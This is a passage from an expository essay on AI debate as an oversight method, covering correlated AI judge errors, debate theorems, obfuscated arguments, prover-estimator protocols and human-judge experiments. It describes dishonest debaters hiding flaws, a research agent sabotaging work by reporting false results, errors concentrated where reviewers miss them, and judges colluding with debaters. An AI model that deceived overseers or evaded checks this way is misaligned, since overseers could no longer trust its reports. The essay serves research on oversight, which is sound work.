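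"Circular" seems too strong. If the second model tends to make different mistakes from the first, its agreement is some evidence, as with Goldman's two independent experts. The definition excludes this kind of support. A record of being right 95% of the time is neither an observation of the bridge nor a rule that anyone has proved correct, though a reliabilist would give it considerable weight. Romanchuk and Bondar's comparison with Gettier cases is also loose. Smith had good reasons for his belief about the man with ten coins, whereas a laundered claim has poor support that looks good, and it may well be false.

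Still, the council's register is a boundary of the kind Romanchuk and Bondar describe. One judge's leaning is recorded as "unsafe", and engineers later treat the entry like the result of a load test. They also describe a program in which one AI agent makes a claim, a second replies that the analysis is correct, and the system marks the claim "validated". An automated debate that keeps only the AI judge's verdict comes close to this.

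But a debate can add the kinds of support that their definition asks for. When Khan and colleagues' program marked a quotation as accurate, the judge gained an observation about a story she could not read. When the footbridge judge worked out that a crowd would weigh 60 tonnes, she applied arithmetic to figures that both engineers accepted. The engineers may have known all this already, in which case the hearing produced no new information, but the judge now had better grounds than their say-so. The charge therefore applies less to a verdict based on a checked calculation, which has earned part of its authority, than to one that merely followed whichever engineer sounded surer. The second kind of verdict is only as reliable as confidence is as a guide to who is right.

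### Three judges who agree

Suppose the true side is more convincing in 60% of disputes about bridges, and the judge always picks the more convincing side. If she has no other information about a case, her verdict has a 60% chance of being true. If the engineer's route depends on five such verdicts about unrelated matters, the chance that all five are true is only about 8%. But if the register lists each one as settled, he may think the route is almost certain to work.

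The council might appoint two more judges and go by the majority. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

Two extra judges raise accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. Unanimous verdicts are right about 77% of the time, since all three judges are right in 21.6% of cases and all three are wrong in 6.4%.

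Now suppose that the three judges make the same errors, perhaps because the same manner of speaking impresses them all. They always agree, so together they are right only 60% of the time, no more often than one judge alone. An engineer who sees a unanimous verdict and assumes that the judges erred independently will be 77% confident in it, when only 60% confidence is justified.

Judges who watch the same debate are likely to make the same errors. In this example, the false side argues better in 40% of disputes, and judges who go by persuasiveness will all get those disputes wrong, however many judges there are. Holding separate debates between different debaters would probably help more than adding judges.

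Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI judges share errors on a simpler task. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

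*n* = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*],

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if they are identical, nine judges are worth one. The correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6.

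The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was right on 90.9% of them. Unanimity was therefore some evidence that the label was right, but unanimous labels were wrong about once in eleven times, compared with about once in ten thousand under the independent-voting model. Some of these errors may have been defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators had disagreed. The models were also labelling sentences rather than judging arguments, so the correlation between their errors could be higher or lower in debates.

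Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that the two types agreed with each other more than with the correct labels. Shared training or the human raters' unwritten conventions could explain this, but the data could not separate the two explanations.

An AI judge can also share an error with the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks as right any wrong answer that it would have given itself. In a debate, the side defending such an answer would start with an advantage, and adding judges with the same belief would only increase the majority for it.

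### Whether a verdict has to be knowledge

If a verdict deserves only 60% confidence, nobody would normally say that the judge knows the answer. Legal philosophers disagree about whether that matters, since courts have to decide cases even when they can't know what happened.

In *The Gettier Problem and Legal Proof*, Pardo (2010) argues that the gap between truth and justification that prevents knowledge in Gettier cases can also undermine a legal verdict. In one of his examples, police officers plant drugs in a motorist's car and testify against him, and the court convicts him of possession. He did have other drugs in the car, but nobody found them. The conviction is correct only by luck, like the verdict on the bridge with bad foundations. In another example, which the book chapter *Safety* quotes, a video shows what looks like the only taxi in town hitting a pedestrian. It is the taxi,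 but the jury doesn't know that hundreds of other cars in the town look identical to it.

The philosopher Sarah Moss makes knowledge the standard of proof. Enoch, Fisher and Spectre report her view in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* that defendants have a right not to be convicted on anything less. She extends the account to civil cases by arguing that a degree of confidence can amount to knowledge, so a court may know that a defendant is *probably* liable. Her idea suggests that the council could improve its register by recording probabilities. If the council has good evidence about how often its hearings go wrong, it may know that the bridge is 60% likely to be unsafe without knowing that it is unsafe.

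Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think that the law should not care about knowledge for its own sake. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) begins with two versions of a bus accident. In one, an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time identifies a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of error is the same, yet they say that courts will typically rely on the witness but not on the market share. They explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same.

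They think sensitivity matters for knowledge, but they deny that courts should give up accuracy to get either. They ask readers to choose the criminal justice system their children will live under. System A does better by philosophers' standards, perhaps because its courts convict only when they know that the accused is guilty. System B meets those standards less well but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing System A would be a kind of "epistemological fetishism". Their later paper extends the argument from knowledge to justification and every similar status.

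Moss replies that nobody can know that an innocent person is guilty, so a rule of convicting only when the court knows the defendant is guilty could never add a false conviction. Enoch and colleagues answer that a legal system can only tell jurors to *try* to follow such a rule, and jurors who try will sometimes fail. Whether trying makes them more accurate is an empirical question. Enoch and colleagues agree with Pardo that something is wrong with the motorist's conviction, but suggest that the problem may be the police misconduct rather than the missing knowledge.

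They also allow that an individual juror might properly refuse to convict without knowledge. The Israeli judge Aharon Barak told them he would acquit if he thought guilt was only 90% likely. They compare judges to baseball umpires. The people who write the rules of baseball may think about television ratings, but an umpire should call each pitch as he sees it. Similarly, a developer could choose among debate procedures by their error rates alone, while each judge tries to find the truth in the case before her.

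The choice between the two systems is easy partly because Enoch and colleagues stipulate which one makes fewer mistakes. A council deciding how to hold hearings about metal fatigue may not know which kind of hearing makes fewer mistakes. In that case, whether its judges could see the flaws for themselves is some of the best evidence it has about accuracy. The council therefore has a reason to care how judges reach their verdicts, even if it ultimately cares only about accuracy.

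Sensitivity also matters to debate because verdicts create incentives, a point Enoch and colleagues make about courts. Suppose 98% of the crowd in a stadium got in without paying, and a court will convict anyone present on the strength of that figure. If John goes in, the court will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to pay. Similarly, a debate judge who always votes "safe" because 98% of bridges of this type are safe will be right nearly every time, but no debater can change her verdict by being right about this particular bridge. Training on her verdicts would therefore not reward a debater for finding a flaw in the drawings. A less accurate judge who responded to flaws might be more useful for training.

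### What a defender of debate can reply

A defender of debate can use the argument about the two systems to answer the laundering charge. If courts can do without knowledge, so can the council, provided its hearings are reliable enough for the decision at hand. A 60% chance that a bridge is unsafe may justify closing it for a day of tests, but hardly demolishing it. But this reply works only if users have roughly the right figure. An engineer who cares only about accuracy will still make bad decisions if he mistakes 60% for 95%.

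Printing an accuracy rate beside each verdict would help, but the rate has to come from similar cases. If 95% of the council's verdicts had been right overall, but only 60% of those about metal fatigue, a clerk who wrote "95%" beside a metal fatigue verdict would be quoting a real statistic but giving the verdict more authority than the council's record on that subject justified.

A defender can also point to the transcript. Romanchuk and Bondar imagine an investigator who asks why a system made a harmful decision and is told that an expert tool recommended it. When the investigator asks what observations the tool relied on, the answer is "patterns in model weights", and the investigator can trace the decision no further. By contrast, an auditor with the transcript of a debate can compare a quotation with its source, redo a calculation, or put an unanswered objection to another engineer.

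The auditor can't tell from the transcript why the judge voted as she did. The judge may have ignored the sound calculation on page two and followed the confident speech on page five. An auditor with the same background may fall for the same speech, and her approval will then look like confirmation, just as the votes of the two extra judges did. It would help if the judge wrote down which step decided her vote, how confident she was, and whether she had verified the step or taken it on trust. The clerk could copy that note into the register, where the engineer would see it without reading the whole transcript.

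The remaining reply to the charge is that many debates serve a purpose that doesn't require knowledge. Developers often want verdicts as a training signal, which only has to be right more often than the alternatives. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), which compared debate with consultancy for people judging claims about COVID-19, warns that capable models can also mislead the raters in ordinary training through subtle errors and selective evidence. Suppose unaided raters pick the true answer 55% of the time and judges of debates pick it 60% of the time. A developer who rejected the debates because 60% falls short of knowledge would be left with the less accurate signal.

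How much the better signal helps depends on how the errors are distributed. If the wrong 40% are scattered at random, true answers still win more often than false ones on every kind of question, and training can favour them. But if judges are always right on some topics and always wrong on others, training will teach the model false answers on the topics they get wrong, and no one could detect this from the 60% average alone.

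This reply also covers only what happens during training. Suppose the developer later tells customers that they can believe the model's answer about a bridge because it learned by debate. The 60% was the accuracy of the judges' verdicts, and the trained model may be more or less accurate than that. Unless the developer tests the model's answers, the customers are in the same position as the engineer reading the register.

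## Mathematical models: when honest argument is guaranteed to win

A proof that debate favours true answers would give the people who rely on a verdict a better reason to trust it than the procedure's reputation. Computer scientists have proved several theorems of this kind, and economists have studied a related question about interested parties who advise a decision-maker. All of them had to simplify debate to prove anything about it, so how well a theorem applies to an actual judge's debate depends on how closely that debate resembles the simplified one.

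### What perfect debaters can settle

The first theorem comes from the 2018 proposal and belongs to computational complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time and memory a computer needs to answer them. Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge, whose time is limited, as a program that runs in polynomial time. This means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move.

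Without debaters, this judge can answer only the questions she can work out herself, a class that complexity theorists call P. If an adviser can give her a solution to check, she can also settle questions in the class NP. She might need centuries to find a route of under 5,000 kilometres through 500 towns, but if somebody shows her one, she only has to add up the distances. If no such route exists, the adviser has no proof to show her that is as easy to check.

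With a second debater, the judge can settle more questions. Let *H* be the judge's program, *q* the question, and *x* and *y* the debaters' statements. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", and *H* = 1 means that the judge decides for Alice.

| Statements the judge hears | Alice wins under perfect play if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One, from Alice | some *x* gives *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
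| Two, from Alice and then Bob | some *x* gives *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y* | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many, taking turns | for some *x*₀, whatever *x*₁ is, there is an *x*₂, and so on, with *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins from a given position in Go when the number of turns is limited. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE extends far beyond NP.

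The proof uses a textbook result that every PSPACE question can be written in the form in the last row of the table. Alice chooses the statements that only have to exist, and Bob chooses the ones that could be anything. If the true answer is "yes", Alice has a winning reply to whatever Bob does, and if it is "no", Bob has one to whatever Alice does. The debater on the true side therefore always wins under perfect play. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy because they do not expect any trainable system to answer every question in PSPACE.

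### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose Alice defends the footbridge with a computer simulation of a crowd walking across it. The simulation has 1,024 steps, and each step uses the position and speed of every part of the deck to calculate where the parts will be a moment later. Alice says the deck ends up almost still, and Bob says it ends up shaking badly. The judge could check any one step with a calculator, but she doesn't have time to check them all.

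In the protocol that Irving and colleagues describe for such disputes, Alice first states what the deck was doing after step 512. She is claiming that the first 512 steps lead from the agreed start to this midpoint, and that the other 512 lead from the midpoint to her final result. If that result is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then states the midpoint of that half, Bob points to one of the resulting quarters, and so on. Each choice halves the number of disputed steps, so ten choices leave a single step. The judge works out that step from Alice's figures and checks whether the result matches Alice's. A simulation of a million steps would take only twenty choices.

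The judge has verified one step out of 1,024. If she had picked it at random, she would have learned almost nothing from finding it correct, because a random check misses a single error 1,023 times out of 1,024. Her check is informative because Bob chose the step, and he would have chosen a false one if he could.

If the step is wrong, she has seen for herself that Alice's account contains an error, though the final result could still be right if two errors cancelled out. If the step is right, she can only infer that the other 1,023 are right too.

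That inference assumes that she is right about the step she checked, that Bob can tell which half is false, and that both debaters are playing close to an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy. If Bob could find the error but plays carelessly, he will lead her to a sound step and she will accept a false conclusion.

Irving and colleagues had doubts about all three. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. The debate ends with one small inference about "free functors", a term the judge has never heard. She may see that the inference follows from statements both sides accept, but Irving and colleagues ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand. They also note that if one debater, Alice, is much stronger than the other, Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Finally,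 they worry that training could cycle instead of reaching equilibrium. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and one could then go back to lying and win for a while.

The protocol also needs a simulation with no randomness. If each step included a random gust of wind, Alice could choose 1,024 gusts that were each plausible but implausibly calm as a whole, and Bob could not point to any single step as false.

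### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge must read. They count bits, the ones and zeros in which a computer would store the question and the transcript. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in her computation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one that is wrong. If there are *m* operations, the judge needs log₂(*m*) bits to read which one Bob named and three more to read the disputed result and its two inputs. That makes

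log₂(*m*) + 3

bits in total, or about 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

Any question that debate can settle efficiently provably has a protocol in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge cannot do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, she has to read at least 20 bits, because with fewer, her possible reading paths could not cover all million bits.

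Debate saves work only for the judge. Alice still writes out a million results, Bob still has to find the false one, and the theorem assumes both have unlimited computing power. A judge who reads 23 bits has verified very little herself, so her verdict depends almost entirely on Bob's ability and motive to expose any false result Alice gives.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update* (2020), which reports on their experiments with human debaters and judges. They found rules to counter several dishonest tactics, such as evasiveness and ambiguous wording, but none to counter what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, a debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side can find the flaw.

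Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Quick mathematical tests show that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but she would have to solve the challenge to say which. If she instead presents the test and a proof that it works, her opponent can reply that the proof must contain a mistake. Each debater is then telling the judge that the other has made an error, without being able to say where.

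Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking her proof is far easier than finding the factors. They were more troubled by ordinary physics questions, about icebergs and a ball on a string, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, they choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argue that the subclaim supports the answer, and then repeat the procedure to defend the subclaim. After many rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

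Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed, and nobody knows which. If the judge checks ten steps at random, she will find the flaw 1% of the time. If she initially thought "no flaw" and "one flaw" were equally likely, finding ten sound steps would raise her confidence in the argument from 50% to only about 50.3%. An argument that fails only if 100 of its steps are flawed would be much easier to test, because ten random checks would find at least one of the flaws about 65% of the time.

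Small doubts also add up over the steps of an honest argument. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up had dozens of steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

With debaters who have unlimited computing power, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, and more if the debaters may cross-examine saved copies of each other. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may use random numbers and occasionally err. She would then trust only what the debaters could have written out and proved in full. Experts often know more than they can prove this way, because they rely on concepts and instincts built up over many cases. A judge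 would have trouble learning such things from a debate even if both debaters knew them.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and her opening reward depends on how closely Bob's own estimate agrees with her. She then breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly and loses if she didn't. In earlier rounds, she can also earn a reward by spotting that Bob's new estimates don't fit his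 old ones.

Take the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw. Alice might divide it into ten parts, then divide one of those into ten, and then into ten single steps. Bob says that her conclusion is false and that each of the ten parts has a 10% chance of containing the flaw. In the next round he says 1% for each smaller part, and then 0.1% for each step. The judge finally examines a step that Bob called 99.9% likely to be right. Suppose Alice says that this figure is too low. If the step is right, she gains 0.001, and if it is the flawed one, she loses 0.999. Because she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her average gain from the challenge is

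0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Obfuscation has earned her nothing, and Bob never had to find the flaw.

Now suppose that the argument has no flaw and Bob gives the same figures dishonestly. Every step the judge examines is right, so Alice gains 0.001 each time. But she would also have gained 0.001 in 999 out of 1,000 debates about the flawed argument. After ten debates, the two cases would look identical 99% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only to honest provers whose arguments are stable. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of differing from the truth,

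P(the conclusion comes out differently) ≤ *ρε*.

The lower *ρ* is, the less the conclusion depends on any few subclaims. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Here *ρ* is 4, because Bob cannot consistently deny the conclusion unless he gives those 60 studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can easily expose errors that large.

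If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable at each of the debate's *d* levels, she earns an expected reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) by answering honestly. If she sometimes answers falsely, a suitable Bob can limit her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit holds whether or not her arguments are stable, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Alice will lose with a true answer if she can defend it only with an unstable argument, and a judge who sees her lose cannot tell whether her answer was false or her argument was unstable.

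Bob's side of the guarantee also has limits. The bound on his computing effort contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for the ten in the example. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing him requires the true answers, so a developer would have to rely on training to find him. The guarantee covers averages over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

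*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this last limit with simpler rules. Alice states an answer to each subclaim. If Bob can show that her argument exceeds an agreed limit on *ρ*, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure alone. In the drug example, he would pick one of the 60 supporting studies. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 15 of her claims about those studies are false, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one. With five such levels, his chance of leading the judge to a false final claim is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 repetitions would catch Alice with 99% probability, whereas the full argument would have 90⁵ final claims, nearly six billion. This guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best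 strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the debaters and the judge can learn the human judgement of a final claim only by asking for it. This limits what debate can do for long chains such as the 1,024-step dispute, where both halves must hold at every stage, so *ρ* is 2 and ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If Bob could not run the simulation himself, the judge would need about 820 checks to be right 90% of the time, which is hardly better than checking everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check formal proofs of the mathematical subclaims and using debate for those that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

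*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that debate may fail on questions with uncertain evidence because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if all 60 favourable studies used the same faulty blood test, a majority of studies would be a poor guide to whether the drug works.

### What the theorems still need from people

In all these protocols, a human judgement settles the final claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what this requires in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper sketches one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that training had brought the agent close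 to equilibrium, that agents close to equilibrium answer correctly nearly all the time, that continued training would keep the agent that way during use, and that its remaining errors could not add up to a disaster.

For the claim about correct answers, Buhl and colleagues imagine an impossibly long process in which a human judges the end of every path through the tree of possible arguments. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following a single path. This helps only if the long process would find the truth, which requires human judgements free of serious systematic error, because training does not average out such error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

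A developer could measure such errors only on questions that have an answer key. On other questions, it could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. No one knows how small the systematic error has to be. People cannot judge every training debate, so a model would usually judge in their place, and the developer must also show that this model imitates them faithfully and is not colluding with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

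Even a judge who is right about every final claim can reach the wrong verdict if she sees the claims separately. Alice might use "safe load" to mean a standing crowd in one subclaim and a marching crowd in another. Each subclaim could be true, yet together they would not show that the bridge is safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate does not prevent this.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for judges who are sometimes systematically wrong. It assumes that the judge errs on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob may then choose a rule that marks up to that share of questions, and replace the judge's answer with his own whenever the debate reaches a marked one. If *ε* is 1%, Alice needs an argument that survives whichever 1% of the judge's answers Bob overrules. If the debaters'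 abilities are unlimited, having such an argument is also enough for her to win.

The remedy depends on which set of questions the judge's 1% error rate is measured on. A judge might err on 1% of the questions people normally ask her, but trained debaters may bring her very different ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives a reason to expect this, since training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. In the worst case, she could be wrong on every question the debaters bring her. Irving accepts that the error rate remains an assumption whichever set of questions is used.

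One reader of Irving's proposal objected that it may give Bob too much power. The questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer that matters. For example, if fewer than 1% of the judge's questions concern metal fatigue, Bob could mark them all, and Alice could never establish any claim about fatigue that depended on the judge's answers.

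### Rivals who hold the facts

Economists study a decision-maker with a different limitation, who can follow the reasoning but must get the facts from other people. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties who can offer verifiable information brings out everything relevant.

They found that a rival may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated enough and knows what each party wants and what information exists. Suppose a builder holds a certificate that grades his bridge from 1 to 5, and the council knows this. A builder with a 5 will show it. If he shows nothing, the council can infer that the grade is 4 or less, so a builder with a 4 will show his certificate too. The same reasoning continues down the scale, so a council that sees no certificate can conclude that the grade is 1.

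A council that had never heard of the certificates could not draw this conclusion. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally solve the problem for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker. Two builders who both sell steel bridges might compete on price while both keep quiet about rust. Competition works better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If one engineer wins exactly when the other loses, any fact that bears on the verdict helps one of them, and that engineer will want to show it, so the judge doesn't need to know in advance what to ask about.

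Judged debate builds in this opposition of interests, but a debater must also be able to prove the facts. If an engineer felt the old bridge sway last winter but recorded nothing, his opponent can deny it, and the judge has only one person's word against another's. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if neither side can ever reveal how the coin landed.

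Debaters with opposed interests also cannot reveal a fact that neither of them knows. Suppose half of all such bridges have cracked foundations, and an inspection detects existing cracks 70% of the time. If the engineer attacking the design has inspected the foundations and reports no crack, the chance of one falls from 50% to about 23%. If he never inspected them, his silence leaves it at 50%, so the judge has to know whether he looked. Rivalry makes an inspection more likely, because an engineer who is paid only if he wins has a reason to look, whereas an adviser on a fixed fee may not bother.

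### Whether a conditional guarantee is enough for knowledge

The theorems show that if certain conditions hold for the judge, the debaters and the question, the honest side can expect to win, which makes the judge reliable. According to simple reliabilism, her true verdict is knowledge whenever those conditions hold, even if she has never heard of the theorems. If one of them fails, for example because Bob can't find errors, her true verdict might only be lucky.

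The safety condition requires more than the good average that prover-estimator debate guarantees, since a system with a good average could still be wrong on most questions about metal fatigue. Li and colleagues' guarantee comes closer because it applies to each question, provided the judge is right about the final claims and the debate runs often enough.

If knowledge can't depend on false steps in reasoning, then whether the judge knows the answer depends on why she believes her verdict. If she reasons that Bob would have found any error, but he was only guessing, her belief rests on a falsehood even if Alice's answer is true.

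Anyone who thinks a judge must have good reasons for trusting the procedure will want evidence that the conditions hold. A theorem cannot supply that evidence. Researchers can find out whether judges are right about small final claims, and whether opponents find the flaws in the arguments they see, only by watching people and AI systems debate. Even the proof takes some trust. Three researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an early version of the prover-estimator paper, and later joined as authors.

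## Experiments with human judges

Experiments with human judges have been less strict than the theorems. A person with limited time reads a whole exchange, or takes part in one, and then picks an answer, which the experimenters check against an answer key.

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who have read the story can usually answer the questions, while people who haven't do little better than guess. An experimenter can therefore create an expert and a non-expert by giving the story to only one of two people.

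### Short debates that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, about half of which were correct. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

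The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. They could look through the story during that time, but at 5,000 words it was too long to read in full. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw both sides' extracts, and in a third they saw the extracts and the arguments.

Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable, since one of each pair defended a wrong answer.

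The writers had worked separately, so a judge saw two arguments and no rebuttals. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them. The time limit might explain both results, although pilot tests with limits between 60 and 120 seconds gave almost identical accuracy. The arguments may also have added little because the judges had the story in front of them and a good extract showed them where to look.

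### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 members of New York University's debating team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the system highlighted as genuine. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so judges depended on the debaters for nearly everything. In 91% of debates, judges began between 45% and 55% confident.

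Judges reached the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

The scoring rule, which penalises judges for each extra round, gives a sharper comparison. A judge who declines to listen and says 50% scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Following the sceptic's advice to ignore persuasive speakers would therefore have raised the average score in consultancies and slightly lowered it in debates.

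The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the set of debaters changed over the summer. Some participants were also members of the research team. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model, replaced the human speakers, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 repeated its quotations and argued weakly for wrong answers, so judges could often tell when an AI consultant was defending one.

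Khan and colleagues got better debates out of GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, by generating sixteen drafts of each speech and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. They trained 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. On 47 test questions about stories hidden from them, judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The 60% doesn't depend on an adviser who lies half the time, as the consultancy figure does, so the gap between 60% and 88% shows that people learned a good deal from the debates.

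### Arguments or quotations

It is less clear how much the judges in these experiments learned from the debaters' reasoning and how much from the genuine quotations from the story. They took the reasoning partly on trust, but they could interpret the quotations for themselves. If the quotations account for the gain, the debaters helped mainly by finding relevant passages.

Neither experiment gave human judges the quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues came closest. Their judges did best with extracts and no arguments, but could also see the story. Khan and colleagues ran the comparison with an AI model as judge. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily when they didn't have to quote, and without verified evidence they could invent a different story in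 which the wrong answer is right. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can offer such evidence.

The amount of quotation cannot explain why judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Consultants supplied about 402 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 from the two debaters together. By the end, a consultancy had revealed 5.8% of the story on average, and a debate only 3.5%.

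One explanation is that debaters quoted more useful sentences. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that would expose him. Michael and colleagues read the roughly 25 consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly, and in 52% of them she had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote it. Milgrom and Roberts predicted this behavior for parties with opposed interests who can prove what they say. The judge only has to understand the passage once she sees it.

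Michael and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it. Consultants had no opponent, so they had to support more of their claims with quotations. By this explanation, debate judges were trusting the procedure, much like Goldman's novice, who watches which expert leaves objections unanswered. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by showing one group of judges a full debate and another group only its quotations. If both groups were equally accurate, the debaters' claims and their failures to refute each other would not have improved the judges' accuracy.

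### Judges who already have an opinion

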